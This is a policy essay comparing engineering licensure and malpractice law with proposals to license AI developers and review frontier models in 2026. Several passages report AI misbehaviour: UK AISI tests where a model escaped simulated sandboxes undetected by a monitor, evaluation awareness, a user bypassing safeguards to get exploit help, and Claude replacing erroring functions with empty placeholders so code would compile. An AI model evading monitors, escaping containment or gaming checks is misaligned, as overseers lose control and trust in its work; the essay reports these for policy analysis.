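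Shared weaknesses also affect backup safeguards. Suppose a developer has two safeguards and each misses 1 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one attack in 10,000, but if the same attacks get past both, they will miss one in 100. *R-BED* recommends against assuming independence without evidence. Developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another, as UK AISI notes, and two similar models may well miss the same things.

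### Proofs about ordinary code

Some parts of an AI product are much easier to check than the model. The software that controls access to the model's weights, or confines the model to a sandbox (a restricted computing environment), is ordinary code. Programmers can sometimes prove that such code has a certain property for every input the proof covers, and a computer can check each step of the proof.

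These proofs used to take too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No auditor could read that much, but an auditor can run the proof checker, so these proofs are even easier to recheck than a beam calculation.

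However, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model of the code and its own specification, meaning the precise statement of what the code should do. For one library, for example, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but they don't show that the library does its job correctly.

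An AI model is harder to check because nobody knows how to write a specification for it. An explanation of a software flaw may help a defender fix it or an attacker exploit it, so "never help an attacker" is hard to state mathematically. Researchers have proved narrower properties of neural networks, mostly for networks far smaller than a frontier model. For now, proofs can make the software around a model more trustworthy, but auditors have to judge the model itself by testing it.

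### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Engineers have also approved structures they didn't fully understand. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on July 1, 1940, with the third-longest span in the world and an unusually narrow, shallow deck. Leon Moisseiff, one of the country's most respected bridge designers, had calculated that the deck could resist the steady sideways push of winds much stronger than it was likely to meet. Theodore Condron, an engineer who reviewed the plans for a federal lender, thought the deck was too narrow and recommended widening it, but eventually accepted the design.

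The deck moved so much in the wind that drivers nicknamed the bridge "Galloping Gertie". On November 7, in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, the deck began to twist. The twisting changed how the wind pushed on the deck, which made the twisting worse until the deck broke apart. Moisseiff's calculations had treated the wind as a steady force, so they couldn't predict this. The official investigation found that the bridge met the accepted standards of its day.

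Engineers had licenses and codes long before they understood how wind can make a bridge deck twist, which suggests that AI licensing need not wait for a complete theory of how models work. But the engineers' ignorance mattered less while suspension bridges had heavier, stiffer decks, and it became dangerous when designers moved to slender ones. Frontier AI developers make a similar move away from tested designs with nearly every model they train.

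Engineers also learned from the collapse by putting scale models of bridge decks in wind tunnels and reproducing the twisting. They gave the replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, a wider and much stiffer deck. Wind-tunnel tests became normal for long bridges. They are useful because wind acts on a carefully made scale model in much the same way as on a real bridge. AI evaluators can't yet predict as dependably from a test how a model will behave in real use.

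### What an AI auditor can attest today

An auditor can attest to the developer's process, the controls around the model and the results of particular tests, but can't yet certify a frontier model's safety the way an engineer can certify that a beam meets the code.

The nonprofit METR's (2026) evaluation of Mythos 5.2 is a good example of a limited statement. It describes what METR had observed about one early version of the model as of September 23, based on access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

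Auditors can test controls by attacking them. UK AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, even though UK AISI had turned off its safeguards. When it did try, 45 percent of its attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's report. A monitor that was adequate for an earlier model may not be adequate for a newer one, so an attestation about controls should name the model they were tested with.

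A developer's process includes its reasoning as well as its records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes graded claims, for example that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely", and lists evaluation awareness among the limitations. By September, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. An auditor can check whether the cited tests took place and whether the conclusions follow from them, and identify where the argument depends on judgment.

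A careful report on the 3,000 tests would give the date, the exact model version and safeguards, and how the auditor chose the requests. It would put the failure rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided that real requests resemble the tests and the model treats them the same way. A statute could require auditors to sign for more than this, and a court could hold them liable if they were wrong, but they would have no reliable way to check the additional claims.

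## The seal, personal responsibility and malpractice

American engineers sign for a design by putting a seal on it, a paper or electronic stamp with their name and license number. As NSPE (2018) explains, the seal attests that the person in responsible charge of the work was licensed, and it identifies that person to officials and courts if the work turns out to be bad. It doesn't promise that nothing will go wrong.

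### What a seal commits an engineer to

Cities generally won't issue a building permit for a large structure until they receive sealed drawings, and the contractor can't lawfully start without the permit. An engineer who refuses to seal a design can therefore hold up a project worth far more than the engineer's fee.

An engineer may seal only work over which they had responsible charge. NSPE takes this to mean involvement from conception to completion, so an engineer who only reviews finished drawings doesn't qualify. In Missouri, an engineer commits a misdemeanor by sealing plans that someone else prepared without the engineer's immediate personal supervision.

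Engineers also have a duty to refuse unsafe work. NSPE's code of ethics requires them to approve only documents that meet the applicable standards. If a client or employer overrules them in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify whoever overruled them and any other appropriate authority. The client can look for another engineer, but the replacement would also have to take responsible charge.

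An engineer who makes a mistake can face both discipline and a lawsuit. A state board can reprimand or fine a license holder, or suspend or revoke the license, even if no one has been hurt. Losing a license can end a career, and insurance can't restore the license, but boards rarely revoke one. Florida's board renewed 41,603 licenses in the year to June 2025 and processed 192 complaints about engineering practice. It suspended two licenses and revoked none, according to figures published alongside Raybon (2025), *Regulation in the AI Era*, an article by the board's executive director. These figures alone don't show whether Florida's engineers are careful or its board is lenient.

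People who are injured or lose money because of an engineer's mistake can often sue the engineer personally for damages, but they usually pursue the firm, which has more money and carries professional liability insurance. The insurer pays for negligent mistakes up to the policy's limit, and the policy normally covers the firm's employees. The engineer who made the mistake may therefore pay very little even when the victims are compensated.

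### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Both kinds of responsibility followed the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. On July 17, 1981, during a crowded tea dance, the fourth-floor walkway and the second-floor walkway hanging directly below it fell into the lobby. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

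In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways. Where a rod passed through a steel beam under a walkway, a nut beneath held the beam up. The upper part of each rod carried load from both walkways, but each nut carried load only from the walkway it supported.

Havens Steel, which was making the steelwork, ran into fabrication problems and proposed two sets of rods. The first set would run from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway, and the second would hang the lower walkway from the upper one. The roof rods would carry the same total weight as before, but the upper walkway's connections to them would have to hold twice as much because they would now support both walkways.

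The fourth-floor connections carried the load of one walkway in the original design and two after the change. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal agency that investigated, found that the original connections would have had only about 60 percent of the strength the city's building code required. Doubling the load halved that to about 30 percent, close to the Bureau's own figure of 31 percent. The walkways could barely support their own weight and had almost no capacity left for people.

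The drawings carried the seal of Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm G.C.E. International. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, had done the work under Gillum's supervision. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections. But his drawings made them look finished, and left out the loads that Havens would have needed to design them. When Havens proposed the second set of rods, Duncan didn't do the necessary calculations before approving the change and telling the architect it was safe. A G.C.E. technician asked about the change, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept."

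The engineers had another chance to find the mistake. Poor workmanship caused the lobby roof to collapse during construction, and the hotel's owner then paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole lobby. Gillum promised to look at every connection personally. G.C.E. reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both engineers grossly negligent, which it defined as showing "conscious indifference to a professional duty." In January 1986 the Missouri licensing board revoked both men's licenses and the firm's certificate. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses* reported that the vote was unanimous. The appeals court upheld the revocations two years later. It threw out one finding against Gillum about the false assurances because the board hadn't charged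 him with it.

Gillum had argued that he couldn't accept responsibility for drawings by Havens's staff, whom he had no authority to direct. But Missouri law made engineers responsible for a whole project once they sealed any of its plans, unless they disclaimed particular documents under seal, and Gillum had disclaimed none. Both men also argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but the court held that custom couldn't override the statute. It noted that a fabricator's employees didn't need licenses, because Missouri had its own industrial exemption, and found it inconceivable that the legislature meant to excuse licensed engineers from responsibility for decisions made by unlicensed people.

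The court also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, because they had breached their duty by the time the unsafe design went into the building. A damages claim, by contrast, requires a loss. Victims and their families received roughly $140 million in settlements and judgments, much of it from the hotel's owner. The engineers could lose their licenses, but they could never have paid that amount. G.C.E.'s total fee for the job was $247,500.

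### Customary care

Custom didn't help the Hyatt engineers before the licensing board, but it can decide a malpractice suit. In an ordinary negligence case, by contrast, the jury asks what a reasonable person would have done, and it may conclude that a whole industry has been careless. The best-known American example is the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about if they'd had working radios. The court held the owner liable even though few tugs carried them.

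Doctors and lawyers are treated differently. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that the jury in a professional malpractice case may ask only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customs, not whether the customs themselves are reasonable. Expert witnesses normally have to establish what the customs are, and a method that only a respectable minority uses can count as a custom. If tug captains had been professionals in this sense, expert testimony that they customarily sailed without radios might have won the case.

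Choi argues that courts should make this exception for an occupation if its practitioners have to rely on judgment because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes are unavoidable even when the work is competent, and society needs the service anyway. Without the exception, juries would keep blaming doctors for deaths that no doctor could have prevented.

A license isn't one of the conditions. Choi notes that courts have "deprofessionalized" engineers and architects in some cases by second-guessing their experts and applying the ordinary standard of reasonable care. So licensing AI developers wouldn't automatically give them the legal position of doctors, and courts could give them that position without a license.

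Choi thinks people who build AI models have a weaker claim to the exception than ordinary programmers do. A programmer designs a program's logic, while a modeler chooses a network structure, a training method and data, and lets the training process produce the rest. Those choices involve guesswork, but modelers mostly pick from a short list of options that have worked before. Choi also expects tests of AI models to provide more objective evidence of care than software testing does. Harmful outcomes are unavoidable, so the second condition holds. In 2024, Choi mainly doubted that the third did, because society could still manage without AI.

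Choi therefore recommends strict liability for now, under which developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The precedent is early aviation, which an influential summary of American law classed as "ultrahazardous" in 1938. Airlines gradually escaped that treatment as flying became safer and more common. Choi expects AI to follow a similar path, toward ordinary negligence where experts can agree on standards and toward professional malpractice where they can't.

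Suppose a model helps someone attack a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer, which had run 3,000 tests before release and found no problems. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could decide that the tests should have been more realistic, even if no competitor did better. Under customary care, experts would have to say how developers normally test. Because the field has no agreed testing code, the developer could probably find a reputable expert to defend almost any serious method. Under strict liability, the quality of the testing would not matter, but the hospital would still have to prove that the model, and not just the attacker, caused the harm.

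Customary care also works badly here because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas medical customs come from large numbers of doctors in many hospitals. If all of these companies test too little, their custom protects them all from liability. Choi acknowledges that a small field can reach consensus more easily, but these companies would be agreeing on the standard by which courts judge them.

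As a reviewer for the law journal Jotwell observes, the professional standard would give legal force to the AI community's ethical norms, which would help people inside companies who want better practices. But it needs norms specific enough that a violation can be identified. Until such norms exist, Choi's case for strict liability looks stronger, though his third condition gets easier to meet as more hospitals and businesses come to depend on AI. Sharma, who wants AI engineers licensed, doubts that changing the standard of care would do much on its own.

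### Sealing work that AI produced

Licensed engineers already use AI, so their boards have had to decide what a seal means on work done by AI. Most boards treat AI as another tool. ASCE (2024) adopted a policy that AI can't replace a licensed engineer's judgment. In 2025 NCEES stated that license holders must check AI outputs independently before relying on them. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors circulated that statement to its engineers in January as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but hasn't made it a rule. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) likewise treats the authority to sign off on work as personal and impossible to delegate to a tool.

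These statements establish who is to blame but not how much checking is enough. An ethics case in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) gives a partial answer. An environmental engineer used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans. NSPE's ethics board concluded that the engineer had lost responsible charge of the plans but had kept control of the report, despite mishandling the client's confidential data and leaving out citations.

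The board compared AI to an intern, whose supervisor sets the limits of a task, challenges the answer and understands it before accepting it. This is sensible, but it conflicts somewhat with NSPE's own position that reviewing finished documents isn't responsible charge. For the report the board found acceptable, the engineer mostly prompted the AI and then thoroughly reviewed the result.

North Carolina has a stricter test. Its licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to control all the input data and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. An engineer can redo the calculation for a floor beam by hand in a few minutes, but doing this for anything large is much harder.

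### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out some common memory errors. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. As he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time and finished in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he had an interest in a good result. But the new version works in practice. Willison (2026) found it inside Anthropic's coding tool, running on what appeared to be millions of devices.

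Rewriting Bun doesn't require a license, but the project is a good test of whether one person can be in responsible charge of so much AI work. Sumner was involved from conception to completion. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files and then started on the other 1,445. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes. At one point he asked for code that would compile, and Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions, as a good supervisor would.

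He couldn't have read everything, though. The rewrite added more than a million lines, and reading them all in 11 days would have meant about 3,800 lines an hour without sleep. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. He merged the new code once it passed all the tests.

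Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that these tests had failed to catch the many bugs in the old version, so they couldn't justify a million unreviewed lines in the new one. This is a fair point about the tests, but "unreviewed" ignores the reading that Sumner did. By July users and developers had found 19 new faults, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust kept an instruction in the version programmers use for debugging but dropped it from the finished product, which someone comparing the old and new code line by line could easily miss.

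Sumner has a reasonable claim to responsible charge under NSPE's test, because he made the main decisions and controlled the process. He probably doesn't meet North Carolina's test, because he could reproduce the work only by spending a year on it with two colleagues.

Bun was also an easier case than a frontier model, because Sumner had an old program that the new one was supposed to match. The developer of a new model has nothing equivalent to compare it with. Nobody could reproduce a model's weights by hand, so North Carolina's test, taken literally, would stop anyone from sealing a model. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading labs, and hundreds of people choose the data, the training methods and the safeguards. Like Gillum, an engineer who sealed the whole model would be answering for other people's work without having examined it, but Gillum could have checked the connection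 in an afternoon.

### Who should sign

The law could require a signature from a named engineer, a named executive or the company. An engineer is the most likely to understand the evidence, and has a license to lose. But the engineer may lack the power to stop a release. In January 1986, the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a vice president signed it. The shuttle broke apart, and all seven people on board died.

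Allan McDonald's refusal to approve the Challenger launch didn't stop it because NASA accepted an executive's signature instead. A building owner can't get around a structural engineer this way, since the city won't accept an executive's approval of the design. An AI law that relied on a licensed engineer would need the same rule. It should also protect the engineer from being fired for refusing, and require the company to show the written refusal to any replacement engineer.

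An AI company's executives have the power to delay a release. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. But executives rely on what their staff tell them, and may sincerely certify something they don't understand. An AI executive could more usefully certify simpler facts, such as that the evaluators had the time and access they asked for, and that the executive read their objections before approving the release.

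The company is the obvious party to pay damages. Victims don't have to work out which of several hundred employees made the mistake, and the company still exists after those employees leave. But if only the company signs, its managers may treat damages as a cost of doing business, and no individual employee has a personal reason to refuse to approve unsafe work.

Missouri disciplined all three: Duncan for the work, Gillum for the seal and his supervision, and G.C.E. for both men's conduct. An AI law could divide responsibility similarly. An engineer would sign the specific claims in the safety report, an executive would sign the decision to release the model, and the company would pay for harm even if neither had been careless.

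An outside AI auditor would sign only for its own tests and findings. Auditors would need insurance, and insurers can price coverage for a statement such as "we ran these 3,000 tests on this version" much more easily than for a statement that a model is safe. If the law made auditors liable for everything a frontier model might do, careful firms would probably decline the work and leave it to firms with few assets to lose.

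## Proposals to license AI developers

American engineers don't need a license to build AI models, and neither do the companies that employ them. Since 2023, scholars, senators and the heads of some AI companies have proposed changing this. A license for individual engineers would be closest to the PE system, but politicians have been more interested in licensing companies and, in 2026, in reviewing the models.

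### Sharma's plan for AI engineers

The most developed plan for licensing individuals is in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a 2025 article by the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma. One of its main examples is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020, some built within four weeks, to help hospitals diagnose COVID-19 or predict its spread. Researchers who evaluated the tools found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested them, and concluded that none was ready for real patients, although hospitals had already used some. Under Sharma's plan, those errors would be malpractice, and the engineers responsible could lose their licenses.

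The essay *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) describes how to license AI engineers. Congress or the states would pass a law requiring a license to build AI. The law would create a licensing body of AI engineers, which would decide what degrees, exams and work experience applicants need and what license holders must do to stay qualified. This body would also write binding codes of conduct and practice guidelines, and define "building AI" so that the definition could change with the technology. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who, for example, never checked the training data for privacy violations. A professional tribunal would investigate and could fine the engineer or suspend or revoke the license. In malpractice suits, courts would apply the profession's standard of customary care. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do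 for doctors.

A profession that controls its own entry requirements can use them to keep competitors out. Sharma replies that licensing companies or products would be worse, because it would push talented engineers into the big firms that hold the licenses. Engineers with personal licenses could leave, start their own companies and show their licenses to investors. The guidelines would also require companies to share information about serious risks, much as it is unethical for doctors to withhold new techniques for personal gain. Sharma adds that even the harshest critics of professional licensing accept it for work that requires great expertise, is hard for customers to judge and affects society widely.

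This is a good argument for licensing engineers instead of companies, but it does little to help a talented programmer who lacks the required degree. That programmer's competitors would set the requirements, and they could also widen their definition of building AI to cover other people's work. Licensing boards have done similar things. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, tried to stop non-dentists from selling teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity from antitrust law, because the state wasn't actively supervising it. A legislature could give an AI board a majority of public members, as California has done with its engineering board, but the board would then have less of the expertise that Sharma wants it to use.

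The pandemic example also suggests that the plan would work best against basic errors. An exam on data and statistics might well have caught people who made such errors in medical software. It would probably help less at frontier developers, where engineers mostly know the basics and the worst dangers come from behavior that nobody yet knows how to test for reliably.

NSPE would extend the existing PE standards instead of creating a new profession. In its position statement, it says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It also wants upgrades to receive the same care as the first launch, which is sensible for products that change every few months.

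NSPE's policy doesn't define "direct impact." Software that controls the valves at a water plant clearly has a direct impact, but a general model that helps a criminal attack the plant may not, because the criminal's decision comes in between. The policy could therefore miss the dangers of frontier models that worry people most. It would also be hard to apply. NCEES ended its software exam because so few people took it, so AI engineers would have to qualify in another branch of engineering, and the industrial exemption would excuse most of them unless states repealed it.

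### Company licenses in 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and take the license away from companies that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits, and tests of whether a model could, for example, copy itself.

Congress never created the agency, and Altman changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before a release would be disastrous. By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for a milder federal framework, which it proposed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). According to *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*, the company wanted this framework to override state laws on the same risks.

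Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee, published their own outline in September 2023. It proposed that an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. License holders would have to test models before release and report incidents, and the body could audit the companies. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program. Neither proposal has become law.

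The third proposal has had more success. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some of them from AI companies, published a paper on regulating frontier AI. They proposed official safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. To enforce the standards, they suggested letting a regulator penalize violations, or licensing the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development. They also warned about the risks of overregulation. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted much of the proposed reporting, but not the licensing, by requiring safety frameworks and incident reports.

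In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, revived the idea of a government veto, this time over AI models. He called for mandatory outside testing of models above a computing threshold and for government power to block those that fail. Coin Insider reports that the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that Amodei based the proposal on the FAA. It would be a full product license, like the FAA's approval of aircraft designs.

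### What the June 2026 order asks for

The government's actual program requires much less on paper. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

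Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners" and help choose those partners. The partners get the model early so they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The order sets no standard a model must pass and doesn't specify what happens if the government dislikes the results.

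The 30-day period was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

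Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that someone had bypassed the safeguards and got a model to identify security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic restored access to Fable with a new safety filter that the Commerce Department's AI lab had tested.

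OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to about 20 organizations that the White House had approved. The list was secret, and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process "the long-term default". According to the Center for American Progress, news came on July 8 that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

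The legal basis for this is weak. According to Just Security, a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress, the order cites none, and the courts would quickly block a system without it. Export controls do have a statutory basis, but they are poorly suited to this purpose. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But as an essay in the Harvard Law Review notes, Commerce's export bureau has said that potential access to something that doesn't exist yet, such as a model's future answers, isn't a release. Commerce could have tried listing the models as controlled items, but the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

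A developer that could win in court might therefore still prefer to cooperate, because a lawsuit could easily last longer than the delay. The program is legally voluntary, but a company that saw what happened to Anthropic has good reason to take part.

An official said at the start of August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The administration discussed it with large technology companies at the White House the next day but didn't publish it. In September a coalition from the left and the right was asking for its release. Outsiders still couldn't read it in mid-October, when Conner listed the open questions about it. Outsiders also didn't know who had access to it, or whether a participating developer could also share its models with foreign governments.

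### Ball's alternative

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, was among the first to call the program a licensing system. In a post for the Foundation for American Innovation on June 26, he complained that nobody knew how to get the license. Even the administration didn't seem to know what safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

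Ball also explained, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that delay is expensive because a developer earns back much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts five months, a 30-day wait uses up a fifth of it. The loss would be smaller if every developer had to wait equally long, since competitors' next models would be late too. A fixed, publicly known waiting period therefore costs developers much less than an improvised one that delays one company but not another.

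Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier had already proposed an alternative in May, which Lawfare says they called a "kick the tires" framework. As the James Madison Institute describes it, developers would agree to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing lab, access to models with "materially new capabilities" a few weeks before release. The government would have time to find threats and warn the people who needed to respond, without a new law. CAISI has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on this basis since 2024.

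On paper this is close to what the order set up, which also relies on developers to hand over models a few weeks early. The main difference is who does the testing. When OpenAI published its blueprint, Ball praised it for giving the job to CAISI, a civilian agency, mostly without classified methods, which he thought would keep testing from turning into licensing. (Ball later joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.)

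Civilian testers would make the process easier to scrutinize, but they couldn't have stopped Commerce from using export controls against Anthropic. The alternative also leaves open what the government should do if CAISI finds a severe danger and the developer wants to release the model anyway. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to report on each new model and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend one that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*. Cities already regulate buildings this way after they open. An inspector can order everyone out of a dangerous building, but the owner doesn't need daily permission to let people in.

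### Big companies and open models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. Training a given kind of model gets cheaper every year, so more people could do it without permission, and those who meant harm wouldn't apply for a license. They thought licensing would also concentrate the industry in a few companies, making AI more dangerous because a single flaw in a widely used model would affect far more people. Howard (2023) similarly argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing would concentrate power and leave society less able to defend itself.

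Compliance would cost small developers proportionally more. If a license takes $10 million of testing and paperwork, it adds 1 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar model and 50 percent to the cost of a $20 million one. Legislators can avoid much of this disparity by exempting small developers. A draft federal bill discussed in *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* would cover only developers with more than about $500 million in annual revenue. But a revenue threshold also exempts a new company that has raised billions from investors and has nothing to sell yet. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules have no revenue threshold.

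Secrecy may favor large companies more than paperwork does, because a startup can hire a lawyer to read a published rule but can't easily get invited to the White House to see an unpublished one. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read the administration's framework were the big ones, and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

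Licensing is harder to enforce for models with published weights. A city can refuse a permit for an unsafe building wherever its designer lives, because the building has to stand in the city. But people can download a model's weights from abroad and run them on their own computers without any official's approval. Since 2023, China has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment, but that rule protects the Chinese public, not Americans who download a Chinese model.

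If an open model with the same abilities appears a few months after the licensed one, the license has delayed the spread of those abilities by only that long. The delay may still be useful, because hospitals and banks could use it to fix the weaknesses that the new model can find. This is roughly why the June order gives trusted partners early access. But a government could get the same delay with a short waiting period and no license.

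The administration seems to have decided against controlling open models, at least the cheaper ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that the administration's framework would leave them out. In July the administration had considered restricting open models, and Nvidia organized an open letter against the idea. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence became news, and that Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, didn't sign. Companies that sell access to closed models gain when the government restricts free ones, so legislators should be careful about taking their advice on this. But exempting open models is also risky. A developer can't withdraw weights once it has published them, so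 a dangerous open model arguably needs more testing before release than a closed one.

### Unclear standards

Ball's complaint about the administration also applies to some of the more careful proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint and found that its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint never defines. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop the missing evaluation methods later, with the companies it will evaluate. The institute says there is no agreed way to measure what a model can do, even for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

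Engineering licensure also began before its standards were complete. Illinois licensed structural engineers in 1915, two years after the campaign for a state building code failed. But those engineers could at least calculate the forces in a steel frame and agree on the result.

A government can have good reasons to keep some of its tests secret. If it published the tasks in a cyber benchmark, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them. NCEES, which has a similar problem with its exams, publishes the topics and rules but not the questions, so candidates still know what to study. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of ability it tests for and the score that makes a model "covered", and keep the tasks classified.

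The law would also have to protect applicants from arbitrary decisions. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a government that licenses speech must decide quickly, allow prompt review by a court and justify any refusal. Courts haven't settled whether AI models or their output count as speech, but if they do, a model license would probably need the same protections. The protections would be worth having anyway, since the agency would be ruling on products worth billions of dollars. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to require public disclosure and access to the courts when that happens.

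### Computing power and building height

Whatever a law licenses, it has to say which models or companies it covers. Illinois defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the draft federal bill uses roughly the same number. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. For the main type of language model, a common approximation of the total is

C = 6 × N × D

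where N is the number of weights the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. Each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A developer that trains a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations. This model falls just short of the Illinois definition. With 34 trillion tokens it would be over the line, though probably not noticeably more dangerous.

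Every threshold has close cases like this, including Washington State's rule requiring a licensed structural engineer for occupied buildings of five stories or more. But the height rule has stayed useful because the collapse of a building of a given height would endanger about as many people now as it would have twenty years ago.

With AI, the danger at a given amount of computing grows as developers find better training methods, so a fixed limit gradually excludes more of the models it was meant to cover. Suppose developers halve the computing needed for a particular ability every six months. After two years, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes a sixteenth as much, about 6 × 10²⁴, and a law that applies only above 10²⁶ would not cover a model trained with that amount.

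Outsiders may also misjudge which models the law covers, because usually only the developer, and perhaps the company that rents it the chips, knows how much computing went into a model.

Legislators could lower the threshold, but then they would also cover less efficient developers whose models use as much computing and are much less capable. One advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training begins, just as an architect knows a building's height before construction. The June order's threshold fits the danger better because it depends on what a model can do. But nobody can apply it until there is a model to test, and the developer's staff may already be using the model by then.

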